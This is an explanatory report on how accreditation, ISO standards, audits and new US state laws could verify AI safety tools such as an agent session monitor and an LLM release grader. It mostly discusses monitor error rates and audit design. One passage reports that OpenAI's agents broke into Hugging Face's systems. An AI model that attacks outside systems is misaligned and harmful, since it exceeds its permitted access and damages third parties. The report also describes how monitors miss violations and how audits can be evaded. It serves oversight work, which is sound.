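A standards body such as ISO writes requirements. A laboratory, inspection body or certifier assesses a product or company against them, and an accreditation body checks whether that assessor is competent and impartial. For example, ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited the accounting firm Aprio (2026) since April 2026 to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ANAB examined how Aprio certifies, and Aprio examines how its clients manage AI, but neither has to measure an AI system's error rates.

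Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other. Those that sign a mutual recognition agreement treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a product does not need a new test in every country. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, has signed one European agreement and two worldwide ones (DAkkS, *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-K-20936-01-00*, 2024). An Australian buyer could therefore rely on an accredited German laboratory's report on the session monitor, though an Australian regulator might still demand its own test.

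Accreditation covers only listed activities. A laboratory accredited to test radios can't present its report on an LLM judge as accredited work. The limits can be narrow even within one kind of test. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025 Standard Application Document* (2024) rules out accreditation for measurements below a laboratory's lowest calibration point or above its highest. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that validated its procedure on 12-hour agent sessions should not claim accredited results for 48-hour ones.

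### What each standard covers

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What assessors examine | What it means for one suspended session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Methods, uncertainty, equipment, staff and reports | A competent laboratory measured how often the monitor is wrong |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Independence, methods and inspectors' competence | A competent inspector examined the installation on a certain date |
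| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | How they evaluate products and decide on certificates | A competent certifier found that a stated version met the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop or use AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks | The company has an organised process for managing the monitor |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Impartiality, auditors' knowledge of AI and time spent on audits | A competent certifier issued the company's 42001 certificate |

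None of these shows that the suspension was right. A product certificate comes closest, because it can state error limits for the version that made the decision.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the most useful of these standards for measuring error rates. It requires a laboratory that designs its own test to validate that test for the intended use. A laboratory that tests session monitors could do this by building a simple monitor with deliberate mistakes and checking that its test finds the right number of them.

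The laboratory also has to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, and if it declares a pass or fail, it needs a documented decision rule that accounts for that uncertainty. Suppose the session monitor has to catch at least 85% of violations, and it catches 176 of 200. The estimate is 88%, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 92%. The monitor passes if the rule considers only the estimate, but fails if the rule requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 85%.

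The standard counts software as equipment, but Salingros (2024) notes in *Guidelines for the management of digitalised systems in laboratories* that few requirements mention computer systems explicitly. A2LA, another US accreditation body, gives an example from materials testing, where two standards for stretching plastic calculate stiffness differently. A laboratory that follows one standard while its software applies the other's formula has not met the test method, even if the machine works perfectly. An LLM judge could fail in the same way if its prompt used one company's definition of harm and the laboratory reported results against another's.

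A2LA also warns that staff who use automated systems often learn to run the software without understanding the equipment. Someone in the laboratory must be able to recognise a suspicious result, though the operator doesn't have to be an expert.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which often relies on professional judgement. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) explains that the new edition names artificial intelligence among the technologies an inspection body may use, provided the body ensures that the technology is suitable and properly maintained. If equipment proves defective, the body must examine the effect on previous inspections. For example, if an inspector used an AI tool to check whether companies pass complete logs to their session monitors, and the tool turned out to misread one log format, the inspector might have to revisit several companies.

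ISO/IEC 17065 governs the certifier that would issue a certificate like the session monitor's. It sets rules for impartiality, evaluation, decisions and later surveillance, but not error limits, which have to come from another document. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), is taking comments on the final draft of a new edition of ISO/IEC 17065 until 28 October 2026.

### A valid certificate and a poor grader

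A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its release grader is unacceptably bad. Suppose the company's written procedure requires the grader to agree with experts on at least 95% of labelled answers. Staff test it on 500 answers, 20 of them harmful. The grader catches eight of the 20 and wrongly marks five of the 480 harmless answers as harmful, so it agrees with the experts on 483 answers, or 96.6%. Staff record the result and a manager signs it off.

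An auditor would find a risk assessment, a procedure, a test and evidence that the company followed its own rule. But the judge misses 60% of harmful answers. If 5% of a new model's answers are harmful, the judge will mark about 2.99% of all answers as harmful, including some harmless ones, and the model will pass a 3% limit.

A good auditor might question why the company measures agreement, since a judge that marked every answer harmless would score 96%. The auditor has grounds to object because ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to evaluate whether its management system is effective. However, the standard sets no minimum sensitivity for the auditor to enforce, and the auditor does not have to run the judge. An accredited laboratory testing the same judge would report that it caught 8 of 20 harmful answers, and that the 95% interval for its sensitivity was about 22% to 61%.

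Management-system certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits, whereas the session monitor's certificate would expire after 12 months. Detailed certificates generally expire sooner, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), which draws on experience with cybersecurity. A certificate that describes only a company's processes can remain valid after a change of model because it contains so little information about the model.

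### Whether accredited bodies can leave out review

These standards restrict how an accredited laboratory or certifier may use automation in its own work. They don't stop a company from letting its monitor suspend sessions or its grader release models, because those are the company's own decisions, not accredited test reports or certificates.

NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) summarises ISO/IEC 17025 as requiring results to be "reviewed and authorized before issue". That clause does not specify whether the reviewer must be a person, but other clauses suggest so, because the laboratory must authorise personnel to review and authorise results, and its reports normally identify whoever authorised them.

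By contrast, LIMSwiki, a wiki about laboratory software, describes approval by an "authorized human or automated process" as a way to comply. The wiki has no authority over the standard, but its reading is defensible if a named person approves the release rules in advance and takes responsibility for every result that passes them. A laboratory should get its accreditation body's agreement before relying on this reading.

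The rule on opinions and interpretations is less open to argument. EA (2025), the association of European accreditation bodies, quotes the requirement that only authorised personnel release them. A laboratory might treat an LLM judge's label of "harmful" as a measurement if it has validated the judge against reference labels and reports its error rates. But if the judge writes that an answer would help someone build a weapon, that looks like an expert's opinion, and an authorised person would have to release it.

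For product certification, ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to assign at least one person to review the evaluation and at least one to make the certification decision. The same person can do both, but no one who took part in the evaluation can do either.

*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), by the British accreditation body UKAS and DAkkS, applies these rules to AI. The bulletin distinguishes between using AI for administrative support, using it to advise a human decision-maker, and attempting to delegate the decision to it. It requires more safeguards as reliance on AI increases, and concludes that under current frameworks final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system". Accredited bodies must also tell their accreditation body when they adopt AI, what it does and how much they rely on it.

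The ban covers the review and the decision, which come after testing. An accredited certifier could therefore use a validated LLM judge to grade 10,000 answers, as long as a person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether to issue the certificate. The bulletin describes itself as guidance on existing requirements, so the ban depends on what each standard says about people.

### The argument over qualified people

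Anastasopoulos (2026) argues in *AI Risks in Conformity Assessment Implementation* that qualified people must decide. He has seen clients answer assessors' findings with AI-written text that cites ISO clauses that don't exist. Language models, he argues, produce plausible wording without checking it and can't declare a conflict of interest or be held accountable for a mistake. He concludes that AI output without mandatory human review is an uncontrolled step in the process.

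His examples support checking AI-written explanations of standards, but he goes too far in treating every unreviewed output as uncontrolled. UKAS described other controls in an earlier bulletin of the same title, in June 2025. The accredited body validates an AI system before use and again after any change that affects the validation. It monitors outputs for trends, takes the system out of service if results look questionable, and examines the effect on earlier work. UKAS mentions keeping a human in the loop only as one possible way to reduce over-reliance.

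Anastasopoulos is right that software cannot be held accountable. That is a reason to make a named person responsible for the system's outputs, but it doesn't follow that this person should review each one. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts makes the ISO/IEC 17065 rule, which requires one decision on a whole body of evidence, easier to justify than a rule that someone must approve every grade.

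### Autoverification in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories have released results automatically for decades, in a practice called autoverification. Suppose an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample. Software checks that the analyser reported no fault and that the result is within the range it can measure. The software also checks whether red blood cells have burst, which releases potassium into the sample, and whether the result has changed implausibly since the patient's last test. If the result passes these checks, it goes to the doctor without anyone in the laboratory seeing it. Otherwise the software holds it for a member of staff.

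Accreditation is compatible with automatic reporting when the standard provides for it. ISO 15189, the accreditation standard for medical laboratories, explicitly allows laboratories to release results without human review. The laboratory must approve and validate the release criteria, check them again after changes and be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how one laboratory increased the share of results its software released automatically from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The software's rules also caught rare faults, such as an albumin result higher than the total protein, which is impossible because albumin is one of the proteins in that total. The 99.5% figure does not measure how many of the released results were correct.

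The release grader could have similar rules. For example, it could hold a score for review when a model does much better than its predecessor on one kind of request but no better on the rest. Staff would then investigate a few odd scores instead of approving every score.

But autoverification is only a partial precedent for unreviewed outputs. It removes the laboratory's review, but a doctor normally still reads the result before treating the patient, and can order another test if a healthy-looking patient has an alarming potassium level. No one checks the session monitor's suspension before it takes effect.

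### England and Wales's forensic code

In most industries, accreditation is voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands it. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK*, for example, says only that assessors should seek it. The rules are stronger for forensic science in England and Wales, where a statutory code of practice, in force since October 2023, requires accreditation for many of the forensic activities it lists, usually to ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratory work and ISO/IEC 17020 for examining crime scenes. The Forensic Science Regulator can investigate providers and order them to stop work. Courts may take a failure to follow the code into account, but such a failure does not automatically make evidence inadmissible.

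The code requires validation as well as accreditation, so even a well-run laboratory has to show that a new method works. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, written for an earlier, non-statutory version of the code, sets out the process. The laboratory defines what users need, assesses the risks and sets acceptance criteria. It then tests the method, reports whether it met the criteria and produces a statement of completion. If another organisation has already validated the method, the laboratory still has to show that its own staff can use it successfully on its own premises.

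The guidance is especially relevant to LLM judges because it covers software whose output can't be checked against a true value. Programs that interpret mixed DNA produce a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the prosecution's account is true divided by their probability if the defence's account is true. Nobody can measure the correct ratio the way they can measure a car's speed.

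The Regulator therefore recommends three kinds of evidence. Scientists should publish the underlying model or have independent experts review it. Testers should run the software on mixtures made from known people's DNA, where the ratio should be above one if the suspect contributed and below one if not. Programmers working separately can check the arithmetic by writing the calculation in two languages and comparing the answers.

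The developer of a release grader could easily adopt the tests on known cases, using answers that specialists wrote to be harmful or harmless. The duplicate calculation would catch mistakes in the program that adds up the grades. It would not work for the language model that judges the answers, because two such models can disagree when both are working as designed, or agree while making the same mistake.

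### AI standards in late 2026

The accreditation standards describe how assessors should work, but they do not specify how to test an AI monitor or how accurate it must be. UKAS and DAkkS tell assessors to look for this technical detail in other standards, which are still incomplete.

ISO and IEC are producing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. One part, published in 2025, outlines how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Others cover verification and validation, red teaming, and text systems that respond to prompts. These documents could help a laboratory design a test for the release grader, but whoever commissions the test would still have to decide how many harmful answers the grader may miss.

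Rules on assessors' own use of AI have moved faster. According to EA's *Publication of the new international standards*, ISO published the new inspection standard on 31 March 2026 and ISO/IEC 17024, on certifying people's skills, the next day. ISO/IEC 17024 has a separate clause on using AI in certification. The e-Assessment Association's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* calls it the first standard in its family to address AI directly, which is fair if the inspection standard's brief mention of AI doesn't count. The article notes that it neither bans nor endorses AI, but lets accreditation assessors examine how a certifier uses it.

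In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and the two bodies adopted measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

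These standards are voluntary, but using them has a legal advantage. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the corresponding legal requirements (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1*, 2025). Without the standards, a provider has to make its own case that, for example, its system is accurate enough.

For some products, an independent assessor called a notified body must check this case. National authorities designate notified bodies and can use accreditation as evidence of a body's competence, though the Act also accepts other evidence. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need a notified body. Providers of these systems can assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards, so the delay to those standards could send more providers to notified bodies. Providers of recruitment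 or credit-scoring systems assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards. AI in products such as medical devices generally follows the assessment procedure that already applies to those products.

A notified body's certificate for a listed system lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Neither the session monitor nor the release grader would normally need such a certificate. An EU company that wanted independent evidence about either tool would have to commission it voluntarily.

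Britain has also started to build capacity. UKAS has accredited BSI to certify AI, and in January 2026 BMTA, the trade association for British testing laboratories, reported that this was the world's first such accreditation. The National Physical Laboratory is to lead a new Centre for AI Measurement.

### Proficiency testing for AI evaluators

An accreditation visit shows that a laboratory has sound procedures and competent staff, but it may not reveal that the laboratory's results are wrong. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. US law requires medical laboratories to undergo this testing for many common tests, usually with five unknown samples three times a year. Laboratories that fail repeatedly can lose permission to perform the test.

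A study described in the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance on DNA mixtures shows the value of such comparisons. British forensic providers examined the same mixtures and largely agreed on which DNA types were present, but they varied widely in how they evaluated and reported them, with some variation even within the same provider. Laboratories that test LLM judges might similarly agree on what a model wrote but not on whether it was dangerous.

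A test for AI evaluators could use 400 recorded answers, 40 of them harmful. The organiser asks each laboratory for the harmful rate, and scores the result with the usual formula:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

The assigned value is 10%. If the organiser sets the standard deviation at one percentage point, a laboratory that reports 10.6% has a z-score of 0.6, which is satisfactory. One that reports 13.4% has a z-score of 3.4, and scores above 3 or below −3 normally require an investigation.

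The organiser also has to score individual answers. A laboratory that missed 12 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones would report the correct harmful-answer rate of 10% and get a perfect z-score of 0, despite missing 30% of the harmful answers.

Many proficiency tests use the participants' consensus as the correct answer, which would be risky here. If seven of ten laboratories used the same language model as their judge, the model's errors could become the official answers, and a laboratory that graded correctly would look like the outlier. Independent experts should set the labels before the test, and the organiser should exclude any answers the experts can't agree on.

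Every laboratory must receive the same material. A hosted model can change between one laboratory's test and the next, so the organiser should send recorded answers or a fixed copy of the model. The items must be new each round, or laboratories could tune their judges to them. A test of session monitoring would need thousands of harmless logs to give a useful estimate of the false positive rate, and a test of dangerous chemistry answers would need secure handling.

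There appears to be no established proficiency-testing scheme for AI evaluators yet. The nearest equivalent is the International Network's series of joint exercises, which began in November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their methods and results. The exercises help government testers align their methods, but they don't give laboratories a pass or fail that an accreditation body could use.

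A laboratory can be accredited even if no scheme exists for comparing its results with those of other laboratories, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires such comparisons only where they are available and appropriate. Two laboratories that test release graders could start by exchanging 200 answers each, grading them separately and having outside experts settle the disagreements.

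## Auditing the system and regulating its auditors

An accredited laboratory can show that the session monitor met its error limits when tested. Customers also need an audit to find out whether the company has kept the monitor in that condition since. Police agencies that run Rapid DNA instruments are audited every year. No regulator appears to have written a similar audit programme for AI monitors, but an auditor could base one on the monitor's certificate.

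### An audit of the session monitor

Suppose an outside auditor examines a year of the monitor's use, or about 12 million sessions.

| Step | What the auditor does | Example of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version | Compares the model, prompt, threshold and tools with the certificate, for every month of the year | The threshold was 85 instead of 90 for nine days in March |
| Draw cases | Picks sessions at random from the company's billing records | The monitor gave no verdict on 4,000 billed sessions |
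| Re-label them | Gives experts the logs without the monitor's verdicts | Experts disagree about a fifth of the sessions involving security testing |
| Recompute the error rates | Uses the experts' labels and violations that the auditor inserts | The company reported half as many wrong suspensions as the auditor found |
| Test the fallback | Creates doubtful sessions and incomplete logs at different hours | On a Sunday night, nobody opened a held log for seven hours |
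| Trace decisions | Follows suspensions from the original log to the notice the customer received | Three customers received no notice |
| Report | Lists each exception, its size and the company's response | The model's provider refused to disclose its server settings |

The company might restore the certified version shortly before the auditor arrives, so inspecting the live system is not enough. The auditor can also replay 10,000 stored sessions from each month through the certified version. If rerunning that version normally changes its verdict on 30 sessions in 100,000, about three verdicts a month should differ from the recorded ones. A month with 15 differences suggests that the company was running something else.

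The auditor draws cases from billing records because a session that never reached the monitor would be missing from the monitor's records. The company should hand over the full list of sessions before it knows which ones the auditor will choose.

The auditor takes 400 of the year's 11,000 suspended sessions and mixes them with 400 unsuspended sessions that used similar tools. A suspended session's log stops in the middle of a task, so the auditor should cut the other logs off at similar points to hide the monitor's verdicts from the expert.

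Suppose the experts judge 12 of the 400 suspensions wrong, or 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Over the whole year, that means about 330 wrong suspensions, or 1 for every 36,000 harmless sessions. At the top of the interval, the rate is about 1 in 21,100, just within the monitor's certified limit of 1 in 21,000. If the experts had judged one more suspension in the sample wrong, the auditor could not have confirmed that the monitor met the limit. When a result is this close, the auditor should label more suspensions before reaching a conclusion.

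To measure how often the monitor misses violations, the auditor designs 200 violations and runs them through test accounts. If the monitor catches 182, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 86% to 94%, which is above the certified minimum of 85%. The company's staff should not see these violations beforehand.

To test the fallback, the auditor should trigger each abstention condition in the certificate, including at night and at weekends, and check that the agent's action stays on hold until an employee decides. If the hold expires after an hour without a reply, the software has in effect allowed the action.

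The auditor can trace forward from the monitor's verdicts to find suspensions that never took effect, and back from agents that stopped to find suspensions with no verdict behind them, perhaps because an engineer added an uncertified rule. If the auditor traces 60 decisions and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of decisions have one.

The company can apologise to the 12 customers whose suspensions the experts judged wrong. The estimate implies that about 318 others were also wrongly suspended, but the audit does not identify them.

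### Auditing controls and repeating the measurement

Many audits examine only a company's controls, the procedures meant to keep a system working properly. For the session monitor, the auditor would read the change procedure, interview staff and check the change records to confirm that a manager approved each new prompt.

To repeat the measurement, the auditor needs the original logs, test accounts, a working copy of the certified version and experts to label sessions. The logs contain customers' files and messages, so the auditor may have to read them on the company's premises after software has removed personal data. The software can also remove evidence. If it blanks out every password, an expert may be unable to tell that the agent copied one.

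Each kind of audit finds problems that the other would miss. An auditor of controls could confirm that employees re-check suspensions every week, as the company promised, without noticing that they agree with almost every verdict because they see it before judging the case themselves. Blind re-labelling would expose this. An auditor who only repeated the measurement might find very low error rates at a company where any engineer can change the threshold without telling anyone.

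Some commercial products now combine an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced one that repeats the tests every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it promising but adds that better methods don't guarantee credible assessors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in demand for it.

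### Levels of assurance

A buyer who reads that a monitor has been "independently audited" can't tell whether the auditor spent a week on it or a year. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposes describing audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the more confident auditors can be in their conclusions.

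AAL-1, or limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. Auditors can query several versions and settings of the model and receive limited non-public information about it. AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes at least months and also covers the company's wider practices. Auditors interview staff from several departments and see internal documents such as unredacted safety cases (a company's arguments that its system is safe). They also get samples of training and testing logs, information on past incidents and partial access to the systems' internals, and they can remove and examine every safeguard.

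An AAL-1 auditor could send violations through the session monitor and count how many it catches, but might struggle to find out which version was running last March. At AAL-2, the auditor could switch the monitor off for test accounts and see what the agents do without it. The auditor would also need customers' session logs to re-label real suspensions, and these are different from the training and testing logs that AAL-2 specifies. A company could therefore have an AAL-2 audit without anyone checking its real suspensions.

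The level also describes the audit, not the monitor, so a company that advertised "AAL-2" without the findings would be telling customers very little.

### A framework tested on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer assessors a more detailed method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" more narrowly than ISO/IEC does, to mean an examination of an AI system's outcomes, usually after deployment. They use "assurance" for work that also covers the process that produced those outcomes, takes place throughout the system's life and aims to help the developer improve.

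Their framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, and an interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group, including people the system affects. A maturity matrix describes several levels of practice for each property the assessor should check. The last part is a report template with recommendations.

The researchers applied the framework to a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to a system. They found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

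This evidence is modest because Kim and colleagues tested their own framework on only two systems, neither of them an AI monitor, and had no comparison with assessors who worked without it. They acknowledge that experts doing one-off assessments might find similar problems, and they ask for larger and longer studies. Still, their framework has been tested, unlike most of its competitors. Earlier work they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

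Their definition of "third-party" is also looser than the ISO/IEC one. It requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so employees from another department of the same company could qualify.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (both texts are available from CalMatters). From 1 January 2029, one of them, *AB 1405*, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

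To register, auditors must list any accreditations they hold and supply their standard operating procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law requires audit teams to be competent, but it doesn't make applicants pass a test, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore weaker evidence of competence than accreditation.

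A registered auditor can't assess its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the client during the previous 12 months. No one may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards.

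The auditor's report must give the scope, the results, the supporting evidence and suitable remedies for any deficiencies. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. These are good requirements, but the law directs the auditor to give the report to the client and does not require either to publish it.

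The more serious limit is the definition of a covered AI audit. It includes only assessments of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for compliance with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer's framework includes the session monitor, a covered audit could check whether the monitor was running as described. But a laboratory that only measured how often the monitor suspends harmless sessions would probably fall outside the definition, and could sell its results without registering.

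CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators considered a broader definition. In an earlier version, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Before that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, it could also be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final wording, auditors assess the company's controls instead of the system's performance.

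SB 813 also creates a voluntary credential. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying suitable metrics and methods. The agency must also consider the auditor's staff, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO could measure the session monitor's error rates, but SB 813 does not require any company to hire one.

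### The executive order and the November proposals

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 brought some of the work forward. The IVO criteria were originally due by 1 January 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish them by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the registry in different places. According to the same summary, the ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

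The order asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it proposed that the state set mandatory standards and license IVOs to turn those standards into tests. The IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would cover training, development and deployment.

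These proposals are not binding. A week later, Newsom announced draft legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If California starts testing systems as well as controls, someone will still have to decide whether monitors count as systems and what error rate is acceptable.

### Illinois, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

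Unlike California's current laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, the law also sets rules for what auditors can access and how audit results are kept and published. Developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, and must report on new models before deploying them.

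The release grader is more likely than the session monitor to matter in such an audit, because a developer might cite the grader's scores as evidence that a new model is safe. The auditor could check that the developer ran the grader and followed its published rule. The auditor might also have people re-grade the answers, depending on how auditors interpret the law. Virginia is at an earlier stage and has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors.

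The White House and several large AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her proposed remedy includes minimum qualifications for assessors, which would help established firms like hers, but her objection is sound.

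In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. California's executive order asked experts to consider requiring each frontier company to have an IVO on site to conduct regular audits and evaluations, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

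An on-site evaluator could learn about a new version of the session monitor the day the company installs it and re-label suspensions from that week, whereas an annual auditor might discover a faulty threshold ten months late. US bank regulators station examiners inside large banks for similar reasons, but those examiners work for the government and have legal powers. An evaluator who enters under a company's voluntary pledge has only the access the company agrees to give.

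| Measure | What outsiders examine | What it offers a customer whose session the monitor suspended |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing directly; the auditor reports to the company |
| SB 813 | Whatever the company hires an IVO to assess | A ruling only if the assessment includes suspensions and the sample includes this one |
| Illinois SB 315 | A frontier developer, once a year | Nothing directly, though published results might reveal weak monitoring |
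| White House accord | Whether a developer's safeguards work | Nothing directly; a review of suspensions would depend on the agreed scope |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer gives them access to | Possibly a prompt second opinion, if they can read logs and overrule the monitor |

### Clients who pay their auditors

In most of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften a finding. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

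The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud became public, as evidence that auditors depend on their reputation. But the risk of collapse did not stop the firm from approving the accounts, so the example is at least as good evidence that reputation is an inadequate safeguard. Reputation is probably an even weaker safeguard for AI monitors, whose misses may never become public.

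The payment terms in SB 813 are meant to limit the pressure. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates to the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This prevents an explicit reward for a favourable report, but the company can still choose a more lenient IVO the next year.

The November report suggests that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Pollution audits provide good evidence for this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true values were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and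 had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assigning auditors would achieve by itself. Repeating the measurements may have been essential, and this check is harder to do for AI monitors because experts can disagree about what counts as misuse. A regulator checking the auditor of a session monitor should therefore include some sessions with clear answers, such as violations the regulator created.

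### Auditors who use the same AI

METR investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate article on the website of the senator who wrote SB 813. The auditor's model might overlook the same behaviour that the developer's safeguards overlooked.

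Suppose the session monitor catches 900 violations in a month and misses 100, and the auditor uses an AI model to search the unsuspended sessions for misses. A model with different weaknesses from the monitor's might find 90 of them, and the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 900/990, or 91%, close to the true 90%. A model built on the same base as the monitor might find only 20, and the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 900/920, or 98%.

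An auditor can hardly avoid using AI tools, because nobody can read a million logs a month. But a violation the tool finds is much better evidence than a report that it found none. A person can confirm a violation by reading the log of the flagged session, but if the tool flags nothing, the auditor still has to show that it would have detected a violation. The best test uses violations that the monitor is known to have missed, since a tool that catches only the obvious ones adds nothing.

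California could address this through SB 813, which requires applicants to list the technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency could refuse to designate an IVO that relied on a client's own models to assess that client, or could require evidence that the IVO's tools make different mistakes. It could also treat free computing credits as a conflict of interest, although a ban might leave small non-profits unable to afford large investigations.

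### Audits as a defence in court

A company might commission an audit mainly for protection against lawsuits. Early versions of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to do so. The first version that dealt with AI gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

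The final law gives much less protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm writing on Mondaq thinks this wording is unclear, but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It advises companies to make a deliberate, documented decision about whether to get an audit.

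One argument for giving audits some legal weight is that they are voluntary under SB 813, and a company that gained nothing from one might prefer not to discover its own faults. An audit can also be used as evidence against the company. If an auditor reported that the session monitor failed on incomplete logs and the company ignored the finding for a year, the report would help a customer who sued because files were stolen through that failure. The report would help only if the customer's lawyers could obtain it and it described the problem clearly, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to ask for a narrow scope.

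The weight an audit deserves depends on what the auditor examined. If a wrongly suspended customer sued, a report that the company followed its change procedure would provide almost no evidence about the suspension. A finding that 3% of suspensions were wrong would be more informative, because it suggests that any particular suspension was probably right. The log of the customer's own session would be better evidence than either, if the company had kept it.

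## Recording results and letting software issue certificates

Auditors and courts can examine a suspended session only if the company kept a record of it, and they need reason to believe the record is genuine. Two US government programmes already base official decisions on machine-generated evidence. NIST tests cryptographic algorithms with a server that checks the evidence automatically. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, collects automated evidence but leaves the decision to people.

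### How NIST tests cryptographic algorithms

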